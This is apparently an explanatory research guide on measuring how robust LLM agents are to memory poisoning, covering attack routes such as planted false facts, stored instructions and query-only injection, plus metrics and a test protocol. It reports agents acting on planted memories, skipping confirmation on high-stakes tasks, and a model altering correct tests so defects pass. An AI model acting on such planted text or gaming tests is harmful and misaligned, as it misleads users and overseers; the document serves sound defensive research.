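# Measuring how robust LLM agents are to memory manipulation: accuracy drop, attack success rate and selection of planted options

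## What is memory manipulation, and what does it mean to be robust to it?

A large language model (LLM) produces text in reply to text. An LLM agent is a program that uses such a model to carry out tasks, often over many steps. The model's output determines which files the program opens, which other software it calls and what it writes to whom. Many agents also have a memory, which is text or records saved from earlier interactions that the agent can read back in later ones, such as a user's preferences, facts from a document or notes on how an earlier job went. Memory manipulation, which many researchers call memory poisoning or memory injection, means causing that memory to hold false, misleading or hostile content.

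An agent may get an ordinary question wrong because of something it stored a week earlier. An agent is robust to memory manipulation to the extent that tampering with its memory does not change its behaviour.

### The memory cycle

At the end of an interaction, an LLM agent saves information to its memory. When a new request comes in, the agent retrieves entries that seem relevant. The model then reads the request and those entries together and answers.

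Sakib and Das (2026), in *Memory as an Attack Surface in LLM Agents*, illustrate memory manipulation with a quiz question. In an earlier conversation, someone tells the agent that Sydney is the capital of Australia, and the agent saves this as a note. Later, a user asks a multiple-choice question about the capital. The question is clean, meaning that its wording is fair and the correct answer, Canberra, is among the options. The agent retrieves the note, the model reads it as background, and the agent picks Sydney. The manipulation could have failed at any step, since the agent might not have saved the note, the search might have missed it, or the model might have read it and still answered Canberra.

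Real memory systems differ in how they store and read entries. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) compared five memory systems under attack. Some memory systems extract short facts from a conversation, some keep linked notes, and others build a graph of who and what relates to whom. A false note may therefore be stored word for word, as a paraphrase or only in part. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) tested two agents that read memory differently, HERMES and OpenClaw. HERMES loads a snapshot of its memory at the start of every session, so a planted entry is in the model's context whatever the user asks. OpenClaw reads its memory only when it calls a search tool.

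The store also changes with use. The survey *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (2025) divides a memory's life into formation, retrieval and evolution. Evolution matters for attacks because an agent that retrieves a planted instruction and acts on it may record that action as a new memory. Yang and colleagues found such memories in all five systems, usually alongside the original planted entry, so deleting that entry may not be enough.

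### How it differs from a hostile prompt

Prompt injection, which is better known than memory poisoning, places a hostile instruction in text that the model is reading now, either in the user's message or in a web page, email or document that the agent opens. Its effect typically ends with the conversation. Memory poisoning "goes after what the assistant is allowed to remember afterwards", says the security analyst David Kasabji in an interview for *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?* (O'Flaherty, 2026).

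Prompt injection and memory manipulation overlap, because a prompt injection can put something into memory. In *What If Prompt Injection Never Left?*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) distinguish where an attack comes from and how long it lasts. Hostile text may come from a user or from outside content, and in either case its influence may end with the session or carry over into another. To test for carry-over, they expose the agent to the hostile text, end the session, discard the conversation and start a new session with a clean request, keeping only what the agent had stored. Across 486 cases and five models, the attack reached its goal in 41.9% of attempts on average. This figure covers more than memory manipulation, because the stored material included workspace files and application data as well as memory in the narrow sense.

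Anyone measuring the effect will not find its cause by inspecting the question. The attacker also doesn't need to return, because one successful write is enough, as Dash and colleagues stress. Yang and colleagues describe an email that falsely says the user wants outgoing invoices forwarded to a certain address. An agent without memory might leak one invoice, but an agent that saves the supposed preference may apply it to every later invoice, long after the email is no longer in its context.

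How long such an entry keeps working varies a lot. In sequences of up to 60 sessions, Yang and colleagues inserted hostile text into a single tool result (the output of software that the agent calls). With the memory system Letta, the agent still carried out the attacker's aim in around 15% of tasks more than 30 sessions later. With the other four systems, the rate fell over time. When the researchers first filled the memory with about 50 harmless conversations, this late effect in Letta disappeared. Persistence seems to depend as much on what else is in the memory as on the planted text.

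### What the planted content can be

The simplest manipulation is to plant a false fact, as the Sydney note does. A note can also mislead without being flatly untrue. Sakib and Das consider one that calls Sydney the most important Australian city in geography questions, which only makes the wrong option look better.

A repeated answer pattern contains no false statement about the later question. Sakib and Das gave their agent a series of multiple-choice examples in which the correct answer was always option C, then checked whether it chose C more often on new questions. The examples are misleading only as a collection, so a reviewer who checked them one at a time could approve all of them.

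False preferences are preferences attributed to the user that the user never expressed. In an example from Dash and colleagues, a web page contains a claim that the user prefers to skip two-factor login checks, and the agent saves it as a personal setting.

A stored instruction is a rule for future tasks. *MemHarmBench* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes an expense report that should name a firm called Northstar Travel as the recipient. An imported note contains an instruction to name Harbor Clearing in future summaries, and the agent keeps this as a default. Someone then removes the note, but when the user asks for a routine summary in a new session, the agent writes a complete one with Harbor Clearing as the recipient. Stored instructions can overlap with false preferences, as in the invoice rule above, which is worded as a preference but works as an instruction.

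The type of content planted affects how well an attack works, but results differ between experiments. Xie and colleagues found average success rates of 73.6% for attacks on facts, 35.5% for attacks on the agent's actions and 6.8% for attacks on preferences. Their explanation is that a model readily accepts a stored fact as context, whereas a planted preference has to displace criteria the agent already uses to choose. But Wang and colleagues got a much larger effect from a planted preference. They showed an agent a seller's image containing a request to favour the lowest-scoring candidate in future rankings. In a later session, the agent did so in 40% of cases, compared with 2.5% when the image was clean. The low figure for preferences is probably due at least as much to the tasks and wording Xie and colleagues used as to anything general about preferences.

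### How the content gets there

Someone with access to the memory store can add or overwrite entries directly. Early research on poisoned agent memory often assumed this access. In *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction*, Dong, Xu and colleagues (2025) objected that real attackers seldom have it and showed that they may not need it. Their attacker acts as a regular user of an agent that shares one memory across users, and the agent itself writes the harmful records while answering the attacker's queries. Such records entered memory in 98.2% of attempts on average, and the intended faulty reasoning appeared in 76.8% of the later test cases.

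Attackers who plant memories through ordinary interaction can also use documents, emails and web pages. Sometimes the text includes an explicit instruction to remember something. In other cases, as Dash and colleagues point out, the agent infers that a passage is worth keeping, for example when it condenses a long session into a summary. A false statement about office network policy can then enter memory without any command because it looks useful.

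The route of manipulation changes what a result means. An experimenter who edits the store directly knows that the false entry is there, so the test covers only retrieval and use. Planting the entry through the agent also tests what the agent saves, so a low success rate may mean only that the entry was never stored. The starting contents of the store matter too. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) tested a query-only attack on agents whose memory already held six correct records about the targeted person. With GPT-4o-mini, the success rate peaked at 38% when the agent retrieved ten records per query, and was 6% when it retrieved three. An agent tested with an empty memory may therefore look more fragile than it would after months of normal use.

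### A case outside the laboratory

Microsoft (2026) reported a practice it named AI Recommendation Poisoning. Companies had put "Summarize with AI" buttons on their web pages. Clicking one opened the visitor's AI assistant with a prefilled prompt, which contained both a request for a summary and an instruction to remember the company as something such as a trusted source. Over 60 days of reviewing links in email traffic, the researchers found 50 distinct prompts of this kind from 31 companies in more than a dozen industries, including health and finance. All of the companies were real businesses, and tools for adding such buttons were freely available.

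Microsoft notes that the effectiveness of these attempts varied between assistants and over time, and that in multiple cases it could no longer reproduce behaviour reported earlier. A count of prompts does not show how many recommendations changed. Measuring that would require giving the same assistant the same request with and without the planted entry.

Security organisations now treat memory manipulation as its own category of threat. MITRE's *Memory*, an entry in a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, covers manipulation of an LLM's memory that persists into future chat sessions. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a software security foundation, lists memory and context poisoning among its top ten risks for agents. OWASP's *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface* (2026) describes a flaw that Cisco's researchers found in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding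 agent. Approving a routine software installation could let hostile content reach the agent's memory and influence its work in other projects. Anthropic blocked that route after Cisco disclosed the flaw.

### Robustness as a comparison

No single score can show that an agent is robust. When Sakib and Das tested their agent with clean memory, it answered about 98% of one set of cybersecurity questions correctly running on GPT-5.4 mini, and about 60% running on the smaller model Phi3-14B. If both versions scored 60% after someone planted false notes, the GPT-5.4 mini version would have lost about 38 percentage points of accuracy, while the Phi3-14B version would have lost none.

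To measure robustness, the experimenter runs the same agent on the same questions twice, once with unmanipulated memory (the clean run) and once with manipulated memory (the manipulated run), and compares the results. The result applies only to the manipulation tested, since an agent that resists false facts may still pick up an answer pattern.

An agent that never read its memory would do perfectly in this comparison, but it would be useless to anyone who wanted it to remember things. Robustness and usefulness also conflict in practice. Dash and colleagues found that HERMES, which saves material more freely than OpenClaw, stored the planted content in 66.67% of cases, compared with 34.25% for OpenClaw. A small difference between the runs is a good sign only if the agent still uses its memory properly in the clean run.

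Researchers describe the difference with three measures:

- Accuracy drop answers the question of whether the agent gets worse. It is accuracy in the clean run minus accuracy in the manipulated run, in percentage points.
- Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of cases in which a stated success event occurred, and it answers whether the attacker got what was wanted. The event differs between papers, from a saved entry to a changed decision, so an ASR means little until one knows which event the researchers counted.
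- Steering gain concerns the planted option, meaning the answer, product, tool or action that the attacker wants the agent to choose. It answers whether that option gains, by subtracting its share of choices in the clean run from its share in the manipulated run.

One measure cannot replace another. Wang and colleagues examined cases in which the agent had saved a rule planted through outside content. In an average of 55.71% of these, the agent adopted the attacker's choice while completing the task and showing no sign of trouble. The Harbor Clearing summary is of this type, and a score based only on task completion would count it as a success. In a quiz, accuracy may hardly change when an agent drifts towards option C, because the agent gains a few extra correct answers on questions where C is right.

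## How do you build a comparison in which only the memory differs?

An agent's answer depends on its memory, but also on the question, on the model's standing instructions and on the software around the model. A fair comparison keeps the rest fixed and changes the memory alone. Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Memory*, describe the steps behind a reply in a notation that, slightly adapted, fits a quiz. Let q be the question, p the prompt (the instructions the model receives every time) and M the memory. A retrieval function R picks out the entries that seem relevant to the question, and the model G produces the answer y:

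y = G(p, q, R(q, M))

In the manipulated run, M′ takes the place of M:

y′ = G(p, q, R(q, M′))

If everything else in the two lines is the same, a difference between y and y′ comes either from the memory or from chance. Language models usually generate text partly at random, so they may answer the same question differently on a second attempt.

Keeping G the same means using the same model version, tools and randomness settings in both runs. Keeping R the same means using the same search method and retrieving the same number of entries. These details can greatly affect the results. Pulipaka and colleagues found that GPT-5.5 stored planted text almost every time in a setup modelled on ChatGPT, but less often in setups modelled on Claude and Gemini. An experimenter who changed the agent's software between the two runs could mistake the effect of that change for robustness.

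The formula also implies that planted text can change an answer only by changing what the agent retrieves. The agent may retrieve the planted entry, or the planted entry may push out a useful one. If an agent reads three entries per question, a new entry that ranks above its usual three pushes one of them out. Logging the retrieved entries for every question makes both effects visible.

### Saving and restoring the memory

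Many agents save something at the end of each task, so after the first question the memory is no longer M. By question 50, the agent may be reading its own notes on 49 earlier questions. In the manipulated run, some of those notes may record wrong answers that the planted text caused. These notes can then lead to errors on questions unrelated to the planted text.

The remedy is to save one memory state, start both runs from copies of it, plant the text in one copy, and restore each run's copy before every question. Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues (2026) work this way in *Remembering More, Risking More*. They reset the agent, replay a set number of past interactions to build up its memory, and then give it the same 40 test requests without letting it save anything.

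Their email agent worked through 1,867 messages from one mailbox at the energy company Enron, from the period before its collapse. Safety violations increased as the agent's memory grew, but they also increased for an agent with no memory, because the emails were becoming more numerous and more sensitive. Someone who tested only the agent with memory could have blamed the memory for an increase caused by the emails.

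A saved state must include more than the memory file. Zou, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *From Attack Success to Attack Severity*, require that neither run be able to alter the other's memory, search index, cache, tool database or task state. If the manipulated agent cancels a booking, the clean agent must still find the booking in place.

In one test case from Zou and colleagues, an agent has to email a summary and the minutes of a meeting to a client, and the only change to its memory is the recipient. They ran 30 matched pairs of clean and manipulated agents with GPT-4o, using six kinds of memory and five repeats of each. In every pair, the clean agent met all three requirements (right recipient, summary, attachment), while the manipulated agent got only the recipient wrong. The subject line, body and attachment were identical within each pair, so the changed recipient is hard to attribute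 to anything but the memory.

Restoring the memory is safer than rebuilding it from the same material. In *MemForm*, Pan, Shao and colleagues (2026) took questions that their agents had answered as intended and rebuilt the memory from the same experiences in random order. DeepSeek V4 Flash then kept the intended answer in 77.5% of cases and Claude Sonnet 5 in 83.5%. Some of these changes may be due to chance, since a lucky answer was enough for a question to qualify, but rebuilding the memory for each run adds variation unrelated to an attack.

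Letting the agent update its memory between runs causes the same problem. According to *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026), repeatedly rewriting stored lessons can make them less useful, and in the clearest case an agent became worse at the problems it had built its memory from. Such an agent's accuracy would drop even without an attacker.

Restoring the memory can also leave too little in it to test. *Persistent Memory in Multi-Agent LLM Inference* (2026) cleared stored material between conditions to prevent carry-over. Its test questions were unrelated to one another, so the agent could retrieve something from memory for only 24% of them. A near-zero effect in such a test is weak evidence of robustness, so the saved state needs entries relevant to the test questions.

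The unreachable questions still served as a built-in control. Memory could not have influenced them, and the measured effect on them was close to zero. A larger effect would have suggested a fault in the set-up.

### The comparison arms

A clean run and a manipulated run are the minimum. Three more runs, or arms, help to explain the difference between them.

| Arm | Memory | What it helps to rule out |
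|---|---|---|
| Clean run | The saved state | That the agent was already getting these questions wrong |
| Repeated clean run | The same saved state again | That the answers changed by chance |
| Placebo run | The saved state plus harmless text | That any added text would have had the same effect |
| Run without memory | Nothing | That the memory has no bearing on these questions, or does harm even when clean |
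| Manipulated run | The saved state plus planted text | (the effect to explain) |

Suppose an agent answers 160 of 200 questions correctly in the clean run, 154 in the placebo run and 130 in the manipulated run. Its accuracy drops by 15 percentage points from the clean run to the manipulated run. The harmless text added in the placebo run accounts for 3 of those points, and the content of the planted text accounts for the other 12. The repeated clean run shows whether differences of this size could be noise, which needs a separate statistical analysis.

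Pan and colleagues use the run without memory as a filter, counting a question only if the agent gives the intended answer both without memory and with clean memory. If the agent then gives the planted answer to such a question, that cannot be a mistake it always makes. But the filter also excludes every question that the agent can answer only with memory, and those are the questions people want memory for.

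Tracing a single failure can also help. *Don't Just Trust Your Memory* (2026) compares a failed run that used memory with a run of the same task without it. In one case, the agent had succeeded in all three attempts without memory, so the memory is a likely cause of its later failure.

When an agent can answer a question only from memory, removing the memory tests whether the experimental setup works. Before the main runs of *Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?* (2026), the researchers checked that accuracy fell to its lowest level without memory, recovered when they supplied the correct evidence, and got worse as they corrupted more of it. These checks exposed four bugs, including one that reused cached replies across repeats, which would have made the agent look far more consistent than it was.

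On a general-knowledge quiz, accuracy without memory may be as high as in the clean run, because the model already knows, for example, that Canberra is the capital of Australia. If accuracy in the manipulated run is lower than in both, the agent would have done better without memory.

### Harmless memories that change behaviour

The placebo run is useful only if harmless memories can have an effect. There is good evidence that they can affect safety, but the evidence on quiz accuracy is weaker.

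Al-Tawaha and colleagues gave office assistants a history of ordinary emails, forms and memos, with no attacker involved. They counted a violation as caused by memory if the agent acted unsafely when it had memory, such as by passing one patient's details to another, behaved safely on the same request without memory, and took the unsafe content from a stored entry. In two invented workplaces, a medical practice and a university registrar's office, the rate of such violations reached roughly 30–50% of test requests with memory systems that search widely through old material, but often stayed at 10–20% with a system that kept mainly recent material. These rates apply to the chosen requests and are not estimates of how often such violations happen in everyday use.

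They are also too high because the language model judge that graded the replies was too strict. A human annotator checked 855 pairs of replies and labelled 21% of those with memory unsafe, against 10% of those without. The judge had labelled 34% and 13% unsafe. Harmless memory still roughly doubled the share of unsafe replies by the human labels, but the gap was almost twice as wide by the judge's. The judge wrongly flagged safe replies much more often when the agent had used memory, so the two arms differed in how they were graded as well as in memory.

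Another of their experiments comes closer to a true placebo test and needs no judge. A coding agent has a stored note about an earlier job, and following the note exposes passwords or similar secrets. The researchers kept the note and the request the same and varied only how much routine developer conversation surrounded the note in memory, from nothing to 20,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). The agent exposed secrets more often as the harmless text grew. There were only 20 test requests, so each one changes the exposure rate by five percentage points, but the rate rose in all seven combinations of model and platform. With GPT-5.4, the rate levelled off at 10% on OpenClaw but reached 30% on another platform, SecLaw.

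This filler was not perfectly neutral either. It included conversations about configurations and services, which may have made handling secrets look routine. Text written without harmful intent can still push an agent towards a particular choice, and *The Memory Trap* (Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues, 2026) found much larger effects of this kind. In its experiments, a user told the agent to stop asking for confirmation during minor coding chores, such as deleting an outdated to-do file, and the agent saved a note about this. In new sessions with high-stakes tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.6 acted without a necessary check in 66–81% of cases, depending on the type of task, and Claude Opus 4.7 did so in 35–58%. Without memory, both did so in under 1% of cases.

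Placebo text should take the same form as the planted text and contain no preference, rule or procedure that the agent could apply to the test questions. Liang and colleagues had agents make legitimate repairs to outdated software tests, then gave them correct tests that caught real defects. In 82.3% of runs with its own notes from the repairs, Claude Sonnet 5 altered the correct tests so that they no longer caught the defect. It did so in 0.8% of runs with raw transcripts of the same sessions and in 3.2% without memory. Notes like these would therefore be a poor placebo for a test of unsafe actions, and comparing a planted note with a placebo transcript would mix up the effects of content and form.

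Harmless text may have little effect on ordinary answers. In *Memory Makes the Difference* (2026), irrelevant memories gave GPT-4o no general benefit and were associated with less attention to the constraints in a request. Memories that looked relevant but were wrong did much more harm, lowering accuracy substantially. *When Does Memory Help?* (2026) reports only small effects from distracting entries, none statistically significant, in a pilot-sized test. A placebo run on a factual quiz may well match the clean run, but the only way to find out for a particular agent is to do the placebo run.

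The difficult part of writing a placebo is getting its relevance right. If the planted note says that Sydney is the capital of Australia, a placebo about cooking may never be retrieved, in which case it cannot show how reading an extra entry affects the model. A note saying that Sydney has a famous opera house would be retrieved, but it might make Sydney more attractive as an answer. A note saying that Australia has six states is better because it is on topic and favours none of the options.

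### Closing the other routes to the question

Planted text can reach the model without passing through memory. The conversation in which someone called Sydney the capital may still be open, or the hostile document may still be in a folder that the agent searches. The agent could then give the wrong answer even with an empty memory, and the experimenter would mistake this for memory manipulation.

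Pulipaka and colleagues started a new session and removed the original document, so that the attack could act only through the stored memory. Zou and colleagues went further and deleted the planted text from the prompt, the inbox, tool logs, caches and any other searchable store once the agent had saved it. The average harm was then 0.446 on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 means that the manipulation took the agent from meeting every task requirement to meeting none. When they restored access to the text through these sources one at a time, the measured harm was higher than 0.446 every time.

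They also give a limit on the error from leaks. Let D be the difference in average loss between the manipulated and clean runs, where loss is the share of requirements that the agent failed to meet. Let κ be the most by which the open routes change the probability of any outcome in one run. Then:

|D with routes open − D with routes closed| ≤ κ(clean) + κ(manipulated)

If leaks shift probabilities by at most 0.05 in each run, the measured harm can be off by at most 0.10. In practice this limit, κ, is hard to know, so it is better to close the leaks than to correct for them. As a further check, Zou and colleagues remove only the altered detail from memory and see whether the harm goes away.

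### Inserting the text or letting the agent write it

Writing the planted text directly into memory tests only retrieval and use, while getting the agent to save it through normal use also tests storage. Direct insertion is not always the stronger attack, even though it skips a step at which the attack could fail. Pan and colleagues wrote the harmful content directly into memory in one condition, and in another put fabricated records into the agent's history and let it draw its own lessons. On multiple-choice questions, direct insertion worked better against GPT-5.6 Luna, which switched to the planted behaviour on 83.0% of the questions that passed the filter, compared with 48.7% for fabricated records. Fabricated records worked better against DeepSeek V4 Flash, at 66.2% compared with 31.7% for direct insertion. The two methods also produced different stored text, so these figures do not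 isolate the effect of how the text entered memory, but they show that a result from one method cannot be assumed to hold for the other.

An agent that rarely stores planted text may still be easy to steer once the text is in its memory. A test that relies entirely on normal use can miss this. Pulipaka and colleagues measured storage separately from later use because some models rarely stored the planted text. In the part of their test on agents' actions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 stored it in only 15 cases, too few to judge what happens afterwards with much confidence. When the researchers placed such entries in its memory themselves, the agent followed them in 60% of cases where the new task was on a related topic.

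A sensible compromise is to plant the text once through normal use, check what the agent stored, and save the resulting memory as the manipulated state for every question. If the agent stores nothing, the experimenter can report that the write failed and insert the text directly into memory for the rest of the test.

### The starting memory as a variable

The choice of saved state is also an experimental decision. In *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, Sunil, Sinha and colleagues compared an empty starting memory with one that already contained correct records. Their agent answers clinicians' questions about electronic health records, and all its users share one memory. The attack tries to make the agent return data for a different patient than the one requested.

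The test of this attack used two small models from 2024, GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. It covered one pair of patients and one question, about the length of a patient's last stay in intensive care, with 50 wordings of the planted text. In one condition, memory started empty, and the attacker sent two queries containing the planted text before someone asked the clean question. In the other, memory started with six correct records, two about the targeted patient and four from general health queries.

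| Starting memory | Records retrieved | GPT-4o-mini: injection success | GPT-4o-mini: attack success | Llama: injection success | Llama: attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | Up to 3 | 100% | 62% | 100% | 52.94% |
| Six correct records | 3 | 26% | 6% | 99% | 0% |
| Six correct records | 5 | 50% | 20% | 93.94% | 13.33% |
| Six correct records | 10 | 100% | 38% | 97.87% | 27.27% |

With GPT-4o-mini, correct records cut injection success from 100% to about a quarter (25% in the paper's text, 26% or 26.67% in its tables). "Injection" is a misleading word here, because Sunil and colleagues attribute the fall to retrieval, with the agent picking the planted records less often when it answered the clean question. The agent ranked records by how few single-character edits separated them from the question. The clean question and the correct records about the targeted patient each contained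 one patient number, while the planted records contained two, so the correct records tended to match better.

Retrieving more records undid much of this protection, but the 100% figures arose largely because the agent retrieved every record in memory. In the tests with more retrieval, the attacker sent four queries, which added four planted records to the six correct ones, and the agent retrieved ten. In the empty condition, the agent could retrieve three records, and memory held only the two planted ones. When the planted records always reached GPT-4o-mini, attack success was still lower with correct records beside them (38%) than without (62%). The correct records seem to have helped both by crowding out the planted ones and by giving the model a better example to follow.

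The sizes of these effects are much less certain than their direction. The 50 trials used different wordings of one attack on one question, and the agent might behave differently with another patient or request. Several of the percentages cannot come from 50 trials. For example, the paper also gives 6.67% and 26.67% for GPT-4o-mini with correct records, which fit 1 and 4 cases out of 15. In the Llama comparison, the researchers cleared the agent's memory between attacks in the empty condition but let queries accumulate in the other, so the fall to 0% mixes the effect of the starting records with the effect of queries left from earlier tests.

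In the coding-agent experiment of Al-Tawaha and colleagues, adding unrelated records to memory made the agent more likely to follow a dangerous note. Correct records on the same subject may compete with planted text, while unrelated ones may only distract from warning signs. *MemoryDojo* includes tests in which the planted text arrives halfway through a series of sessions, when memory already has other contents. A test with a single starting memory doesn't show how the result would change with different contents, so any report of the result should state the number, subject and correctness of the starting records.

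### A protocol for a 200-question test

1. Fix the exact model version, prompt, tools, retrieval settings and scoring rule. Keep the wording of each question and the order of its options the same in every arm.
2. Fill the memory with records that the agent would plausibly have, including correct ones on the subjects of the test. Save this state and note what is in it.
3. Make two copies. Plant the text in one and add placebo text to the other, by the same method and with the same number of entries, similar length and the same general topic. Read both copies to check what the agent stored, then remove the source conversations and documents.
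4. Choose 150 questions on which the planted text has a bearing and 50 on which it should have none. A clear change on those 50 compared with the placebo run points to a leak, carry-over or a broader effect than expected.
5. Try ten spare questions first, including some that the agent can answer only from memory. Check that it fails these without memory and recovers when the memory returns, and that no cached replies are in use.
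6. Ask each of the 200 questions in all five arms, which gives 1,000 answers. Restore the right memory state, search index and tool data before every answer. Run the five arms of a question close together and in random order, so that an unannounced change to the model does not fall on one arm alone.
7. Save the chosen option and the retrieved entries for each answer. Score multiple-choice answers by program. If free-text answers need a judge, hide which arm they came from and have a person check a sample from every arm.
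8. Compare the arms question by question. Report the manipulated run against both the clean run and the placebo run, and repeat the test with at least one other starting memory before claiming that the agent is robust in general use.

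## How much does accuracy fall, and what does the fall hide?

Accuracy is the share of questions that an agent answers correctly. The accuracy drop is easy to compute because it needs only the number of right answers in the clean run and in the manipulated run. But these totals don't show which answers changed from right to wrong, whether others changed from wrong to right, or how much damage a wrong answer did.

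### The four transitions

Both runs use the same questions, so each question is right both times, right then wrong, wrong then right, or wrong both times. In this constructed example, an agent answers 200 questions in each run:

| | Right in the manipulated run | Wrong in the manipulated run | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right in the clean run | 134 | 26 | 160 |
| Wrong in the clean run | 8 | 32 | 40 |
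| Total | 142 | 58 | 200 |

Call the four counts RR, RW, WR and WW, with the clean run first, and let N be the number of questions. Then:

accuracy drop = (RR + RW)/N − (RR + WR)/N = (RW − WR)/N

In the example, this is (26 − 8)/200 = 0.09, so accuracy falls by 9 percentage points, from 80% to 71%. Checking whether a fall of that size could be noise between repeated runs requires a separate statistical test.

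The manipulation turned 26 correct answers wrong and 8 wrong answers right, a net loss of 18 answers, or 9 points. The totals of 160 and 142 correct answers do not show this, because they would fit anything from 18 answers lost and none gained to 58 lost and 40 gained. *Correct Choices, Failed Sequences* (2026), which compares models' answers in different output formats, likewise notes that accuracies alone do not show how far the sets of correct answers overlap. In its tests, a Qwen model improved on some items but got many wrong that it had previously got right.

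Gains and losses can also cancel out completely. *After the Fix* (2026) studies what happens when an agent's stored experience is corrected. In one of its tests, ten tasks went from failure to success and ten from success to failure, so the success rate stayed at 45%.

It helps to report losses as a share of the answers that were initially right, and gains as a share of those that were initially wrong. The agent in the example lost 26 of its 160 right answers (16.25%) and corrected 8 of its 40 wrong ones (20%). *Are You Sure?* (2023) similarly reported how often models abandoned right answers and how often they abandoned wrong ones, alongside the change in accuracy, in an experiment that challenged their first answers.

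The agent's answer may also have changed on some of the 32 questions it got wrong both times. If it first answered that Melbourne was the capital of Australia and a planted note changed its answer to Sydney, the manipulation worked but accuracy stayed the same. The answer-change rate in the example is therefore at least 17% (34 questions) and could be as high as 33% (66 questions). *Prediction Dynamics in Depth-Recurrent Language Models* (2026) reports real counts from comparing a model's early and final predictions on 128 questions. The model corrected 24 answers, changed 7 from right to wrong and switched from one wrong answer to another on 30, so 61 answers changed while accuracy rose by 13.28 points.

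Even meaningless text can make a model more accurate on some questions and less accurate on others. Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, put about 10,000 tokens of made-up words in front of quiz questions. They asked each question 20 times with this text and 20 times without it, to estimate how often the model got it right in each condition. The average of Δᵢ, the change for question i, is the ordinary change in accuracy. They also calculated the average of |Δᵢ|, which ignores direction, and the average loss on the worst-affected tenth of the questions.

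On the MMLU-Pro quiz, the accuracy of Grok 4.20 without reasoning rose by 0.1 points. But after correction for sampling noise, accuracy on individual questions moved up or down by an average of 5.4 points, and the worst-affected tenth of questions lost an average of 21.4 points. The affected questions also differed between models, with an average correlation of 0.00 on this quiz, so a transition table for one model is little help in predicting which questions another will start to get wrong. Some of the 26 spoiled answers in the constructed example could come from adding any text at all, so the placebo run needs its own transition table.

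### Questions that the planted memory does not concern

A false note about Australian cities has no obvious bearing on a chemistry question. Suppose that it concerns 10 of 200 questions, and the agent gets all 10 right in the clean run and all 10 wrong in the manipulated run. If nothing else changes, the overall drop is only 5 points, because the other 190 questions dilute the effect. With p as the share of questions that the note concerns:

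overall drop = p × (drop on related questions) + (1 − p) × (drop on unrelated questions)

Dilution also affects tests of helpful memories. Yang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *What Is This Memory Useful For?*, asked a model questions with and without a stored web page. When they paired pages with questions from the same field without checking relevance, the model failed both with and without the page in about 80% of pairs. Such pairs show no effect even if the page is useful. Accuracy rose from 11.5% to 46.0% when the page contained the answer, but by an average of 3 points on comparable questions that the page did not answer.

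Peng, Feng and colleagues (2026) avoided dilution in *StateWise* by building 150 coding tasks around individual memory records. A record might say whether a shared branch of the code is protected from being overwritten. They changed only that record and kept the rest of the memory, the task and the workspace the same. The share of tasks that GPT-5.6-sol completed correctly and safely fell from 80.7% to 38.7%. This 42-point drop shows how much one false record can reduce performance when the task depends on it. It does not predict the drop across an ordinary working day, when most tasks may have nothing to do with that record.

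Targeted and untargeted questions need separate scores. A memory system can look robust to general tampering but not to false answers aimed at particular questions. *ER-MIA* (Piehl, Xi and colleagues, 2026) tested both kinds of attack on questions about long conversations, using the small model Llama 3.2. It measured F1, which scores the overlap in words between the agent's answer and the correct one. Planting memories that contradicted stored facts, written without knowledge of the later questions, lowered average F1 by 10.1% with the memory system A-mem and by 50.1% with Mem0. Planting one false answer for each test question lowered it by 40.2% with A-mem and by 44.1% with Mem0. A-mem looks far more robust than Mem0 in the first test and about the same in the second.

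The score on untargeted questions shows an attack's side effects. Zou and colleagues call their version the benign utility drop. It is the success rate with clean memory minus the success rate after the attack, measured on a fixed set of harmless tasks unrelated to the attack's target. They tested their own attack, MemHarm, with GPT-4o, a model from 2024, on AgentDojo, a set of office-style tasks for agents that use tools. The attack turned 62.5% of test cases from success into failure, but the benign utility drop was only 2.3 points.

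An attack can thus be severe even when benign utility drops only slightly. The small drop makes the attack harder to notice, because an operator who reruns a general benchmark will see almost no change. In the *MemoryDojo* tests, Yang and colleagues likewise found that overall task performance was only slightly lower on average in runs that included tasks from fields other than that of the planted text.

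### Weak and strong agents

An agent can lose only answers that it would otherwise get right, and gain only those that it would otherwise get wrong. Let A be its clean accuracy, s the share of its right answers that the manipulation spoils and r the share of its wrong answers that it repairs:

accuracy drop = A × s − (1 − A) × r

Suppose that the manipulation makes 10% of an agent's right answers wrong and 10% of its wrong answers right. An agent with a clean accuracy of 98% loses 9.8 − 0.2 = 9.6 percentage points, while one with a clean accuracy of 60% loses 6 − 4 = 2 points. The weaker agent therefore looks almost five times as robust, although both agents' answers were equally likely to change.

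When clean accuracy is very low, it can hardly fall further, which is called a floor effect. Zhang and colleagues warn about this in their results for GPT-4.1, whose clean accuracy on a very hard exam was 3.8%, so its small changes there are weak evidence of stability. In the web-page experiment, adding a randomly chosen page spoiled 14.5% of the answers the model had got right without it. But the model had been right in only about a fifth of the pairs, so the spoiled answers made up about 3% of the total.

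Random guessing gets some multiple-choice questions right, which limits how far accuracy is likely to fall. *Same Meaning, Different Scores* (Kostić, Fallon and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of replacing words in quiz questions with synonyms. This changes wording rather than memory, but the same limit applies to tests of memory manipulation. On MMLU, a quiz with four options per question, Llama-3.2-1B fell by 0.9 points from 25.7%, and GPT-OSS-120b fell by 9.7 points from 86.1%. The study's conclusion that larger models are not necessarily more robust may be true, but this pair is poor evidence for it because guessing would score 25%, so the small model had almost nothing above that level to lose.

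Dividing the drop by the clean accuracy above chance gives a fairer comparison. Qwen3-4B also lost 9.7 points, from a clean accuracy of 66.0%. That is 24% of its accuracy above chance, compared with 16% for GPT-OSS-120b. This correction suits harmless rewording better than planted answers, which can push an agent below chance by drawing it to a particular wrong option.

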